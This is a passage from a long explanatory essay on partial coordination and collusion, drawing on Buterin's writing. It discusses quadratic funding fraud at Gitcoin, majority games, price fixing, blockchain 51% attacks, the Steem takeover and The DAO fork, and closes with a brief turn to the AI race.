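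In Round 14, in 2022, Gitcoin removed the influence that more than a third of the 44,886 contributors had over the matching money, though it estimated that only about 9,900 were fake. Even if it caught every fake, it must also have flagged about 6,200 genuine donors, or more than one in six. Gitcoin partly blamed a cut in human reviews, from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which left the software with less to learn from.

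Gitcoin says the flagging prevented $879,000 (25.4%) of "fraud tax", its term for matching money that fake accounts would have diverted. That figure may overstate the benefit, since many of the flagged accounts were probably genuine. Many of the others were used for "airdrop farming", which means making small donations from many accounts in the hope that the projects would later give free tokens to their donors. Airdrop farming distorts the match just as much as deliberate attempts to steal it.

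### Rewarding agreement between groups

Donors can distort quadratic funding without meaning to cheat. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, proved that the formula gives a project too much money when donors care about each other as well as themselves. In one of their examples, two people benefit from the first project and only one from the second, but that person has many friends who donate for his sake. As the number of friends grows, the second project gets the entire pool. Altruism might help fish farmers police a lake, but it causes problems in quadratic funding because the designers assumed that everyone was selfish.

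Miller and colleagues solve this by counting pairs of groups instead of pairs of donors. Under the original formula, every pair of donors who give a and b adds 2√(ab) to the match, so a hundred donors of $1 make 4,950 pairs worth $2 each, which gives the $9,900 in the earlier table. For any two groups, the new formula adds up the gifts from people in the first group but not the second, and the gifts from people in the second but not the first. It then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root.

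In a company with two departments and nobody in both, a project with 100 donors of $1 in one department gets no match. If 50 of the donors come from each department, the match is $100 before Gitcoin scales the matches to the pool. If 50 fake accounts in one department then give $1 each, the match increases by 41%, compared with 126% under the original formula. Splitting a gift among accounts in the same department doesn't increase the match, because only the department's total counts. The drawback is that one colleague who gives $50 counts as much as fifty who give $1 each, so wealthy donors regain some influence within each group.

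Gitcoin knew too little about its donors to group them by workplace or neighbourhood, so it treated everyone who had given to the same project as a group. As a result, creating many accounts that support only one project earns that project no matching funds. A patient cheat could still get around this, at some extra cost, by having each account also give to a different set of other projects.

Between late 2023 and the study's publication, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 rounds used the new formula or a blend of it and the old one, and gave away around $4 million. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight round managers who were not employees, and all eight thought the new formula distributed money better. In simulations with 25 donors, it did at least as well as the old one at every level of altruism they tested. These results come from the formula's designers, and neither the interviews nor the simulations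 measured how much fraud it stopped.

Half of the managers worried that the new formula discouraged people from taking part. The old formula had rewarded projects for recruiting as many donors as possible, which made the rounds exciting and brought people together. One manager also objected that donors who independently chose the same good projects now lost influence. The new formula does not distinguish this kind of agreement from collusion.

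### Private voting in 2026

MACI is also in use. In January 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) listed a grant for Privote, a voting system based on MACI that runs the site for the privacy category of Gitcoin's 24th round. PSE places the third version of MACI among the five most mature private voting systems on Ethereum, but PSE is not a neutral judge because it also hosts MACI's documentation.

Many DAO members still prefer public votes. Someone who doesn't understand a technical proposal can look at how a trusted expert voted, and people who lend their votes to a representative can check how the representative voted. Public totals can also help honest voters organise. In 2024, while voting was still open, members of Compound, a lending service run as a DAO, called on others to vote against a proposal they considered malicious. PSE thinks such cases are too rare to outweigh the protection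 secrecy gives against bribery and social pressure.

Buterin hopes eventually to do without the trusted operator. The Defiant reports that he endorsed Interfold, a private voting system that still depends on a committee and so far can only add up votes. In an essay that Unchained reported on in 2026, he described obfuscation, a way to encrypt a program so that people can run it without seeing how it works. Together with a blockchain, such a program might count votes without anyone having to be trusted to keep them secret. It would still need a reliable list of eligible voters, and a briber could still offer to pay everyone on it if the briber's side won.

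## Partial coordination: when a group cooperates against everyone else

Vote buyers, colluding donors and attacking miners all cooperate, often very well. Buterin generalised this observation in his September 2020 essay *Coordination, Good and Bad*, which is reprinted in his book *Proof of Stake*. He calls coordination one of the most powerful forces in the universe, since it can bring down a dictator or limit global warming. He writes that everyone cooperating with everyone is much better than "every man for himself", but that not every step towards full cooperation is an improvement.

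He pictures a landscape with total isolation in a low corner and total cooperation in the high corner opposite. The ground between them has some safe places to settle and some deep caves, rather than a steady upward slope. A made-up example with three countries shows how this can happen.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody cooperates** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| **A and B ally to plunder C** | 12 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
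| **All three cooperate as equals** | 11 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| **All three cooperate, but C pays to be let in** | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8 | 33 |

The alliance between A and B is a step towards cooperation, but it lowers the total from 30 to 26. It may also block full cooperation, because A and B have no reason to give up 12 for 11. C could pay them to let it in, and all three would be better off in the last row than under the alliance. But C would then have less than the 10 it started with, even though everyone is cooperating and the total is as high as it can be. How well a country does under full cooperation can therefore depend on which countries formed an alliance first.

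Alexander's country of electric shocks raises a different problem, because its citizens coordinate very well to enforce a rule they all hate. Buterin avoids this case by defining coordination as working together for a common interest, so full cooperation is beneficial almost by definition. His claim about partial coordination has more empirical content.

### Five groups and the people they leave out

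Buterin supports the claim with five examples.

| Who cooperates | What they do | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of Germany or Japan in the Second World War | Sacrifice themselves for their country | The people their country attacks |
| A lobbyist and a politician | Trade a bribe for a policy | Everyone the policy affects |
| A voter and a vote buyer | Trade money for a vote | Everyone the result affects |
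| All the sellers of a product | Raise their prices together | Their customers |
| A blockchain's large miners | Launch a 51% attack | The other miners and the users |

In each case a group defects against a larger group, often the whole world. Buterin calls this collusion, a term he uses for any undesired coordination, including one-sided arrangements such as blackmail.

He also thinks that the outsiders lose more than the group gains. Price fixing shows how that can happen. Suppose a product costs $6 to make, five customers would pay up to $12 for it, and five others would pay up to $8. Competing sellers charge $7, sell ten and make a total profit of $10. The customers' benefit, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, is $30. If the sellers agree to charge $11, they sell only five but make $25, while the customers' benefit falls to $5. The sellers have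 gained $15 and the customers have lost $25. The $10 difference is the value of the five sales that no longer happen.

For the sellers, however, the low price was a coordination failure. They would all rather have charged $11, but each could win customers by undercutting the others, so the price fell to $7. The price-fixing agreement got them out of this multipolar trap. The customers were better off while the sellers were stuck, so anyone who wants to free a group from a multipolar trap should find out who benefits from the trap.

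Insiders can also be victims. If a policy will cost every citizen $100, a voter still gains by selling their vote for $5, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result. But if most people sell, the policy passes and each seller loses $95 overall.

### Why a single price proves nothing

It is often hard to tell whether people are colluding. In Buterin's example, three sellers who act independently might each charge between $5 and $10, depending on their costs and how little they are willing to earn. If they collude, they might charge between $8 and $13, so a price of $8.75 could occur with or without collusion.

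If every price within a range is equally likely whether or not sellers collude, a price of $8.75 is not evidence for or against collusion. A ban on prices above $8 would punish honest sellers whose costs were high. A law against the agreement itself works better, if someone can enforce it, because customers then pay $8.75 only when costs require it.

A cartel is easier to detect from several prices than from one. The price ranges for independent sellers and a cartel overlap only between $8 and $10, and an independent seller's price falls there 40% of the time. If three independent sellers' costs vary separately, all three prices fall there only 6.4% of the time. But a shortage that raised everyone's costs at once could make honest sellers look like a cartel.

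Buterin's heading for this part of the essay, "Evaluate Intentions, Not Actions", overstates his point. His example depends on whether the sellers made an agreement, and making an agreement is an action that can leave evidence, such as messages or meeting records. Good intentions don't guarantee a good result either. In his wartime example, many of the citizens believed they were serving a greater good.

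### A game that no division can settle

Buterin's mathematical argument concerns majority games, in which any group of more than half the players can seize a fixed reward and share it among themselves. He thinks these games strongly resemble politics and corporate governance. The version of the essay in *Proof of Stake* omits this part, but "On Collusion", in the same book, contains most of it.

Economists describe stable divisions of a reward with a concept called the core. A division is in the core if no coalition can break away and make all its members better off. In a majority game with three players and a reward of 1, the core is empty:

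1. Call the players' shares a, b and c. They must add up to 1.
2. Any two players form a majority and can take the whole reward. If a pair has less than 1 between them, they can take everything and split the difference, so both gain. To prevent this, every pair must already have at least 1: a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.
3. Adding the three conditions counts each player twice and gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3. The shares must therefore add up to at least 1.5.
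4. Only 1 exists, so no division meets all the conditions.

Adding players doesn't solve the problem. With 101 players, any 51 can take everything, so by the same reasoning the shares would have to add up to at least 101/51, or nearly 2.

*Coordination, Good and Bad* illustrates the result with a series of shifting coalitions.

| Round | Who shares the reward | A's share | B's share | C's share |
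|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three players | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | A and C | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | B and C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

They start with equal shares of the reward. A and B then cut out C and take half each. C, who has nothing, offers A two thirds to change sides, and A accepts. B, who now has nothing, offers C two thirds, and C accepts. This leaves A with nothing, even though A was in both earlier winning pairs. A can now offer B half, which takes them back to Round 2.

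The game shows how coalitions can keep replacing each other. But the shares add up to 1 in every round, so the game doesn't include the net loss that Buterin attributes to collusion. It also differs from Alexander's traps, because the players have no alternative that all of them would prefer.

Buterin adds that rule designers find it surprisingly easy to deal with one person who acts against a group, but hard to deal with a group that acts against a larger group. For example, the smart contract that used deposits to make two players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma left each player only 1 worse off for defecting. A briber who offers each of them slightly more than 1 can get both to defect, even though the contract still punishes them.

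### What Nash proved

Buterin contrasts majority games with the theory of individual choice, in which, he writes, every game must have at least one stable Nash equilibrium. That claim is too strong, because John Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only for games with finitely many players, each with finitely many options, and only if players can choose at random.

Both conditions matter. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in which the players make fixed choices, because at least one of them would always want to switch. It does have one in which each player chooses each move with probability one third. If two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium at all, because a player who hasn't won could always have named a higher number.

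A Nash equilibrium is stable only in the sense that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players might still gain by changing together, as the two defectors in a prisoner's dilemma would. The core has a stricter requirement, that no individual or group could do better by breaking away, so it can be empty even in a game that has a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose three players each name a partner, and two players who name each other get half of the reward each. If A and B name each other, neither can get more than half by switching to C, and C can't get anything by acting alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It would break down only if C could offer A more than half.

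### Why real coalitions may last anyway

An empty core means that some group could always gain by breaking away, but not that one will. The calculation assumes that the players look only one move ahead. In Round 2 of Buterin's table, A has half of the reward and breaks with B to get two thirds. If A could foresee that this would leave it with nothing in Round 4, it might prefer to stay.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory of coalitions in the 1940s, used a different test of stability. By their test, the divisions in which two players take half each and the third gets nothing form a stable set. No pair can both gain by moving from one of these divisions to another. In any division outside the set, at least two players have less than half, and they can join up and take half each. The theory doesn't predict which pair will form, but it gives each member of an equal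 partnership a good reason not to demand more than half. Someone who demands two thirds leaves their partner with one third, and the excluded player can easily offer the partner more.

Breaking up a coalition can also destroy part of the reward. Suppose that any pair who overturn the existing division keep only v. Equal shares already give each pair 2/3, so if v is 2/3 or less, meaning that the fight wastes at least a third of the reward, no pair gains by breaking away and equal division is in the core. Lawsuits, elections and civil wars all waste something, which helps to explain why people don't constantly renegotiate.

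In many institutions, a majority cannot seize the whole reward. MolochDAO's members can leave with their own money before a hostile majority takes it, and constitutions protect some property and rights from a vote. Buterin suggests that majority games explain why politics may never reach a final, fully satisfactory system. It is plausible that people can always try to reopen a political settlement, but that doesn't establish how often they will succeed, and some governing coalitions last for years.

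He considers the result more useful than Arrow's theorem, a proof that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. But Arrow's theorem is about a different question, how to turn people's preferences into a group decision, and it applies even if nobody makes a deal.

### The third person

In an exchange with Nathan Schneider, the media scholar who edited *Proof of Stake*, Buterin gave a simpler account of how the problem starts. Schneider had argued in *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* that systems built on economic incentives leave too little room for politics, by which he meant public discussion of the common good. He drew on interviews with people from thirteen blockchain projects.

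One of his examples was Kleros, an online court whose jurors deposit tokens and earn rewards for choosing the winning answer. In December 2020 it had to decide, for a betting market, whether Joe Biden had won the American presidential election. The jurors ruled that he had. But they didn't deliberate, and each had a financial reason to guess what the others would say.

Schneider wondered whether such a system could ever produce solidarity, which involves fellow feeling and sacrifice. The closest word he could find in crypto's vocabulary was "coordination". He thought strangers who urge each other online to hold their tokens have little in common with workers who occupy a car factory.

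Buterin replied that between two people, more coordination can only be good. With three, two can combine against the third, so preventing some kinds of coordination becomes valuable. He regards managing this as the essence of politics. In his account, finance emerges when a system doesn't try to prevent collusion, because anyone who holds a position of influence can sell it to the highest bidder.

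The majority game supports his argument. With two players, a majority requires both, so neither can be outvoted and every division of the reward is in the core. Once a third player is added, the core is empty.

But Buterin's claim about two people holds only if both are free to refuse. On an island with two castaways, one might threaten to burn down the other's hut unless he hands over half his food. If the victim complies, the two have coordinated in the broad sense that includes blackmail, and he is worse off even though no third person is involved.

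The reply also leaves part of Schneider's objection unanswered. Buterin describes politics as deciding who can team up with whom, and he takes everyone's goals as given in his games. Schneider was interested in how people come to share goals, perhaps by talking to each other. It is hard to explain a striker who gives up wages for a colleague as someone who has merely found a profitable coalition.

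### Unions, boycotts, alliances and climate clubs

Solidarity is an awkward case for Buterin too, because a strike is a clear example of partial coordination. A trade union resembles a cartel because its members agree not to sell their labour below a certain price. The agreement leaves out the employer, the customers and anyone who would have done the work for less.

Yet a union can make people better off overall, for example in a town with one factory, where each worker's labour is worth $20 an hour to the owner. Ten people would work for $10 an hour, five more would need $16, and the owner has to pay everyone the same. He can hire ten people at $10 and keep $100 an hour, or fifteen at $16 and keep $60, so he pays $10. If a union then wins $16 for everybody, the owner loses $40 an hour, the original ten gain $60 between them, and five more people have jobs.

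In a town where many factories competed for workers and already paid close to $20, a union that demanded $25 would put people out of work. The same kind of agreement among workers is harmful in this town and beneficial in the other because the employers had different amounts of power to begin with.

Boycotts are harder to judge in terms of money. For more than a year from December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused to ride the city's segregated buses. In April 1933 the Nazis organised a boycott of Jewish businesses throughout Germany. In both cases a group withheld its custom to put pressure on outsiders. But the Montgomery residents wanted equal treatment and the Nazis wanted to persecute a minority, a difference that doesn't appear in a description of who coordinated with whom. Buterin's advice to look at intentions works better here than it did for prices.

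Partial coordination can also stop the harm caused by another group's partial coordination. In the Second World War, the Allies worked together to stop the harm in Buterin's first example, and they excluded Germany and Japan as deliberately as those countries had excluded their victims. An alliance that acts only when somebody attacks a member need not threaten peaceful neighbours. But neighbours who doubt that it will stay defensive may arm themselves, and this may lead to an arms race.

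In a climate club, which the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015, countries that cut their emissions charge tariffs on imports from countries that don't. Suppose a country outside the club gains 5 from the club's cuts and would pay 2 to cut its own emissions. Without a tariff, it gets 5 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it free rides. A tariff that costs it 3 reduces the value of staying out to 2, so joining becomes the better choice.

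The club therefore works only if it threatens outsiders with harm. Unlike a cartel's customers, these outsiders benefit from what the members do and can escape the penalty by joining. But a poor country that can't afford the cuts has to pay the tariff, much as country C had to pay A and B, for a problem it may have done little to cause.

### Who decides what is undesired

If collusion means undesired coordination, what counts as collusion depends on whose point of view we take. Buterin generally takes that of a person designing a set of rules, for whom coordination is undesired when it defeats the purpose of the rules. Someone designing a vote, for example, doesn't know which party ought to win, but does know that voting works better when people express their own opinions than when they sell their votes.

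A whole society has no such designer. The dictator in the essay's opening would call an uprising against him undesired, and it would count as undesired under the rules he wrote.

Buterin's remark that collusion makes the world as a whole worse off suggests a more independent standard, comparing the outsiders' losses with the members' gains. By this standard, the $11 price was harmful and the factory union was beneficial. But people can reasonably disagree with the result. If the sellers were poor coffee growers and the customers were rich, some people would want the growers to have the extra $15 even though it cost the customers $25.

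Any claim of harm also needs a baseline. When 999 fish farmers fine the one who refuses to use a filter, they make him worse off than he would be if he could pollute freely. But if the baseline is a clean lake, he was harming them. To decide who the victim is, we first have to decide whether he had a right to pollute, and we can't do that by counting coalitions.

Size isn't a reliable guide either. Two of Buterin's five examples need only two people, and a single bribed politician can harm millions. A LessWrong commenter on *Don't Sleep on Coordination Takeoffs* feared mass movements, pointing out that coordination is only a tool and that people might use it to spread a religion by violence. The commenter first suggested that resistance to coordination could be a public good, then called this too extreme and praised small projects such as neighbours building a playground.

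If people call coordination "collusion" only after it has turned out badly, the word doesn't help them predict which agreements will do harm. In all five of Buterin's examples, the members harm people who had no say in the agreement and can't easily escape its effects. Stag hunters don't do this, because the hare hunters lose nothing by being left out. The examples suggest asking of any new agreement whom it would harm and whether those people could refuse.

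Asking these questions would have flagged all of Buterin's examples, but also the factory union and the climate club. The questions are therefore better for finding agreements that need a closer look than for deciding which ones to forbid. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would need one too.

### Buterin and Alexander

The essay never mentions Moloch, but in an earlier essay in *Proof of Stake*, about how blockchains should make decisions, Buterin quoted Alexander's warning against fixing one Moloch-ridden system by putting it under the control of another. Alexander thought it was sometimes good enough to set several systems with different weaknesses against each other and leave people free to abandon any that became terrible. Buterin drew on this when he recommended that blockchains consult developers, coin holders and users separately, so that no single group decides everything.

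A note in brackets in that quotation explains Moloch as capture by "misaligned special interests". This differs from the fish farms, where everyone ends up with nothing, because a captured system works very well for the special interest. Corporate welfare fits easily into Buterin's account of partial coordination, though it was an awkward example of Alexander's multipolar traps.

Alexander and Buterin agree that people can produce terrible results without being unusually wicked, and that cooperation could prevent many of those results. They differ on what to do about groups that form before everyone coordinates. Alexander wanted to extend control until nothing remained outside it. Buterin doubts that total coordination is achievable, so he wants to influence which groups can combine, sometimes by making it harder.

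The majority game helps show why this disagreement matters. Suppose that A gets a veto, so that B and C can no longer take the reward without A. A can still take everything with either B or C. Neither pair has a reason to break away only if a + b and a + c are each at least 1. Since the three shares add up to 1, both b and c must be zero. The core is no longer empty, but it contains only one division, in which A gets everything. Alexander's Gardener would end the struggle between coalitions in much the same way, and the other players would depend entirely on its willingness to share.

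## Coordination failure used as protection

A designer can use coordination failure to keep some groups from combining. Buterin developed this idea in two 2017 essays, "The Meaning of Decentralization" and "Engineering Security Through Coordination Problems". Coordination problems are usually a nuisance. Americans might be better off with the metric system, for example, but they would all have to switch at about the same time. On a blockchain, the same difficulty can protect people, because anyone who wants to change the rules has to persuade a great many users to install new software together.

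"The Meaning of Decentralization" gives three reasons to spread control among many people. Ten computers rarely fail at once, unless they all run the same faulty program. Ten people with $5 million each are harder to threaten than one person with $50 million. People who control a system together may also find it harder to collude against everyone else. Buterin illustrated the last point with a photograph of a conference panel whose members ran about 90% of Bitcoin's mining power. Their knowing each other matters a lot if the danger is a conspiracy rather than just broken machines.

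Buterin found it paradoxical that people praised Ethereum's community for agreeing on an emergency fix and releasing it within six days, when miners who could organise that quickly might also organise an attack. He thought a moderate amount of coordination might be best, and gave the example of Bitcoin, where a language barrier between mostly English-speaking developers and mostly Chinese-speaking miners had limited coordination by accident.

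### The fight over Bitcoin's blocks

The second essay grew out of a dispute about Bitcoin's capacity. Each block could hold only one megabyte of transactions. Raising the limit would allow more payments and lower fees, but would make nodes, the computers that check every block against the rules, more expensive to run. Supporters of Bitcoin Unlimited, a rival version of the software, wanted miners to have a large say because miners had so much money at stake in Bitcoin's success. Supporters of Bitcoin Core, the main version, thought miners should put transactions in order and have no power over the rules.

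Nodes matter because they determine which side has to organise. Suppose most miners adopt a new rule. If nobody else checks the blocks, everyone's software follows the miners, and people who object have to organise a revolt. If most users run nodes, their software rejects the new blocks, and the miners have to persuade them to install an update. Buterin ranks the possible outcomes of an attack in another essay, reprinted by HackerNoon as *An in depth look at blockchain validation*. The best is that the attack fails by default, the next best is chaos, with users disagreeing about which version is correct, and the worst is that the attacker wins by default. Chaos hurts honest users too, but attackers have less reason to try if they can't count on a clean victory.

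Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Unlimited Miners May Be Preparing A 51% Attack On Bitcoin* (2017) discussed the danger that miners would try to kill off the version with small blocks. No such attack came. In May 2017 dozens of companies, including miners with more than 80% of the network's computing power, signed the New York Agreement, which would have doubled the block size limit. The organisers called off the increase in November for lack of support. By then, people who wanted much larger blocks had left to start their own currency, Bitcoin Cash.

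Miners with most of the mining power had failed to impose a rule that many users rejected, but it is less clear that users won. Buterin compared two accounts of the dispute in *Some reflections on the Bitcoin block size war* (2024). In one, users defeated a clique of miners and exchanges. In the other, a clique of developers defeated the users, helped by a company that stood to profit from selling ways around the small blocks.

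Buterin had mostly sided with the big blockers. He was frustrated that their opponents demanded a consensus of users without ever saying who the users were or how to count them. The big blockers then collected signatures from major companies, the only practical evidence of consensus they could think of, and their opponents called it a cabal. But he also disagreed with those who wanted miners to decide everything. He thought they would probably have changed their minds if the miners had voted themselves bigger rewards.

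### Why an attack is harder to arrange than an upgrade

Ethereum's miners used to agree on increases to the gas limit, which caps how much activity fits into a block. Validators now have this power, and in 2025 they raised the limit from 30 million units to 60 million, so they can evidently talk to each other. *Coordination, Good and Bad* lists four barriers they would still face if they wanted to attack the network.

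Suppose five mining companies each have 12% of the computing power. Together they have 60%, enough for a 51% attack, but any four have only 48%.

Some of the people involved may have moral objections to colluding. The security writer Bruce Schneier points out that a lock also reminds a would-be thief that stealing is wrong. Buterin thinks decentralisation has a similar effect, because miners know they aren't supposed to act as one.

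Negotiations may also break down. The attack needs all five companies, so each can demand a larger share of the proceeds, just as any fish farmer could demand payment for signing Artir's contract.

Victims can also counter-coordinate by moving to a fork that excludes the attackers, who may be left controlling a network that nobody uses.

Finally, someone may expose the plan. Suppose the attack would earn each company $10 million, but each would lose $20 million if anyone exposed it. Joining pays only if the chance that the other four all keep the secret is above two in three, so a company would need to think each of them more than 90% likely to keep it. Every employee who knows about the plan adds to the risk.

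Raising the gas limit is much easier. Nobody is ashamed of it, so the miners can discuss it in public and a leak does no damage. The miners with the other 40% of the computing power can join in, so none of the five is indispensable. Most users either benefit or don't mind enough to start a fork.

However, these barriers are better at stopping shameful secrets than harm. The wartime citizens in Buterin's example were proud of what they were doing, so moral reluctance would not have stopped them. Fear of informers can also protect a dictator from people plotting to remove him.

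### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities deliberately make cartel members fear that another member will report them. Under a policy that the US Justice Department strengthened in 1993, the first company to report a cartel can escape criminal charges if it cooperates. The European Commission has a similar programme. In 2016 it fined four truck makers almost €3 billion for colluding over 14 years, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

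A made-up cartel of two companies shows how leniency works. Each will earn another $5 million if both keep quiet. Without leniency, a confession by either would get both fined $20 million each, so neither has any reason to confess. Suppose instead that the first to confess pays nothing, and that if both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives the average results in millions of dollars, with your company's first.

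| | Partner keeps quiet | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep quiet** | 5, 5 | −20, 0 |
| **You confess** | 0, −20 | −10, −10 |

This is a stag hunt, in which a company does better by keeping quiet only if it thinks its partner is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the authority also paid $6 million to the first company to confess, confessing would be better whatever the partner did, and the cartel would be in a prisoner's dilemma like the two bank robbers.

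Authorities can also reward individuals. In July 2025 the Justice Department began offering whistleblowers up to 30% of the criminal fines that result from their reports.

Ethereum automates a small part of this by paying a reward for proof that a validator has signed two conflicting blocks. But the proof consists of the validator's own signatures, so it can't expose a private agreement to keep somebody's transactions out, which a person would still have to disclose. Leniency also depends on an authority that can forgive one offender and punish the others, which a blockchain with anonymous miners lacks.

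### Forks that punish the attackers

When the barriers fail, the victims have to repair the damage. This is hard on a blockchain that uses mining, because a fork can delete stolen coins but not the attackers' machines. In a 2016 essay, Buterin explained that users could change the mining puzzle to make specialised machines useless, but only once. Afterwards everyone would mine with ordinary hardware, and the attacker could attack repeatedly.

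Deposits make repeated punishment possible, because each new fork can delete the deposits of the validators who took part. In Buterin's example, an attack costs the attackers $50 million and the network recovers within days. He thought honest holders might even gain, since there would be fewer coins left. (A shopkeeper who had handed over goods for a payment that the attack reversed would still be worse off.)

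Under this principle, which he calls "skin in the game", people who approve a harmful decision should lose more than people who oppose it. An ordinary election lacks this property because the result affects people who sold their votes no more than people who refused.

Users of Steem, a blockchain that paid people for popular posts, tried such a fork in 2020. Twenty elected "witnesses" and one rotating witness ran the network. Each user could vote for up to 30 candidates, and every vote carried the full weight of the coins that user had locked up, so the largest bloc could fill all twenty elected seats. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had found little turnover among the witnesses and suggested that a few big holders might control the seats.

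On 14 February 2020 the chairman of Steemit, the company behind the main website, announced that he had sold the company to Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron. The purchase included a stock of coins, about 20% of the total according to press reports and 30% according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs. On 24 February the witnesses installed an update that stopped these coins from voting.

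Sun took control on 2 March with help from the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, the exchanges together added more than 42 million units of voting power. Sun's side then replaced all twenty elected witnesses. Buterin had warned a year earlier that exchanges might vote with their customers' coins.

The alliance soon began to break up. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported on 3 March that Huobi and Binance had denied taking bribes and withdrawn their votes. Steemit's lead blockchain developer and head of communications had resigned. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun’s Steemit* (2020) reported that Binance's chief executive had approved the update that installed the new witnesses, but he said the exchange would stay neutral. By then, some of Sun's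 opponents were willing to pay him to leave.

Instead, they left Steem and on 20 March launched Hive, a fork that copied Steem's records but removed most of the coins that had voted for the takeover. Sun kept control of Steem but had no power over Hive.

Buterin presents this as a successful rebellion against a hostile takeover. But Sun also had a reasonable complaint, because a small group froze the votes of his newly bought coins before he used them to take over. In May, Steem's new witnesses used their own fork to take about $5 million worth of coins from accounts that included those of prominent Hive supporters. People can use forks to punish dissidents as easily as attackers, so users need to be free to choose between the versions.

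### Rescue or rewrite

Ethereum's fork after the 2016 theft from The DAO is harder to judge. In *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, Buterin (2016) classed the fund's flaw as "re-entrancy", meaning that one program calls another, which calls the first again before the first has finished. The thief's program requested a withdrawal, then repeated the request before The DAO had updated the program's balance, so the fund kept paying out.

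On 20 July 2016 most of the network adopted a fork that moved the money into a new contract, where The DAO's investors could collect it. Supporters saw this as returning stolen property. Opponents replied that the attacker had only done what the code allowed, and that if a majority could rewrite the rules once, it could do so again for a worse reason. They kept running the original chain as Ethereum Classic.

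Holders of most of the ether counted in an informal vote had favoured the fork, but turnout was only 4.5%. Some voters had invested in The DAO and stood to get their money back.

The fork does fairly well when judged by whom it harmed and whether they could refuse. The main loser was the thief, and people who disagreed could keep using Ethereum Classic, where their coins still existed. But that option was of limited use because, as Buterin points out in the essay on validation, coins under rules you like do you little good if shops and exchanges won't accept them.

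Refusing to intervene also had a drawback. The same essay describes a later attack that reversed more than 3,000 of Ethereum Classic's blocks and stole 807,260 of its coins. One of the network's two main programs couldn't undo that many blocks and stayed on the honest version, so the network accidentally split. The community then chose the attacker's version because it had more mining work behind it. This was consistent with what its members had said in 2016, but Buterin thought they had helped the attacker win.

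### How much control has concentrated

These defences work less well when a few companies hold most of the power. In early 2025 Lido, a service that stakes ether for its customers, held just over a quarter of all staked ether, and the exchange Coinbase held about 11%. Together they had enough to stop the network from finalising transactions, but not enough to censor them. Lido divides its stake among dozens of operators, so an attack through Lido would need many of them to cooperate.

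Control over block contents was more concentrated. Most validators get ready-made blocks from specialised builders, and in early 2025 two builders, Beaverbuild and Titan, produced most of Ethereum's blocks. Two companies can negotiate easily, and each has only one partner who might betray it. They could delay transactions they disliked or charge more to include them, but they couldn't reverse completed payments, and validators could go back to building blocks themselves.

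Large staking services also make the threat of deleting deposits less believable. If a service misbehaved, a fork that destroyed its deposits would take money from thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. Other users might hesitate to support the fork, and the service could count on their hesitation.

Forks also work less well for the many tokens that now represent something outside the blockchain, such as dollars in a bank. A fork copies the tokens but not the dollars, so their issuer has to decide which version of the tokens to honour. *The core functionality of blockchains* (2025), an essay by the Ethereum researcher Dankrad Feist, argues that such assets need less of what he calls hardness, the expectation that the rules won't change, because their issuers provide security anyway. That may be true of the assets, but if people mostly use a blockchain for such tokens, a few issuers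 could decide which side wins a disputed fork.

### When the barriers block repairs

The main objection to using coordination failure as protection is that it also prevents improvements. Arruñada and Garicano (2018), in *Blockchain*, argue that the power to split a network protects its members from hold-up (the exploitation of people who have invested too much to leave) but makes it harder for them to adapt together. A rule that favours early investors would be as hard to remove as one that protects everybody, so coordination failure helps whoever benefits from the existing rules.

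Splitting also has drawbacks, because money is more useful when more people accept it. Shin (2026) argues in *Tokenomics and blockchain fragmentation* that decentralisation works against this advantage. The more validators depend on each other to keep the network in agreement, the larger the rewards they need, and users pay for those rewards through the high fees of a crowded network. Splits can also repeat. After Bitcoin Cash left Bitcoin, its community divided twice more before it settled down.

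One reply is that some mistakes are harder to correct than others. People can propose a rejected upgrade again next year, while victims of a theft may never recover their money. This justifies strong protection for property, but the argument is less convincing when waiting does damage. Buterin thinks rising fees were a major reason Bitcoin failed to catch on for everyday payments, and a later upgrade wouldn't necessarily bring back the shops that had stopped accepting it.

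Forks may also make change easier. *Blockchain Economics* models users of an ordinary ledger as reluctant to leave because its owner controls the records. In the model, a fork keeps those records, so it can compete with the original on equal terms. In practice, Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Cash are both worth far less than the networks they split from, perhaps because copying the balances doesn't bring along the people who accept the coins.

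Ethereum's history supports the reply better, because the network has kept changing despite the barriers. Buterin estimates that its capacity grew about 5.3-fold between 2015 and 2024. He favours meeting higher demand with both more capacity and higher fees, so that if demand rises a hundredfold, each rises tenfold. He also hopes that new technology will settle some disputes by giving both sides more of what they want.

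A system can therefore make routine changes easy while keeping it hard to take people's money or alter basic rights. But somebody has to decide which changes are routine. In the block-size dispute, many big blockers thought they were carrying out Bitcoin's original plan, while their opponents saw a takeover.

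## How defensive accelerationism applies the distinction to AI

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), the essay that introduced defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, Buterin applied both of his worries about coordination to AI. He feared what would happen if AI developers kept racing, and also what people might create to stop them. Ethereum's designers can decide whose consent an attack on the network would need, but nobody has that power over the AI race, in which companies and governments compete under rules that none of them wrote.

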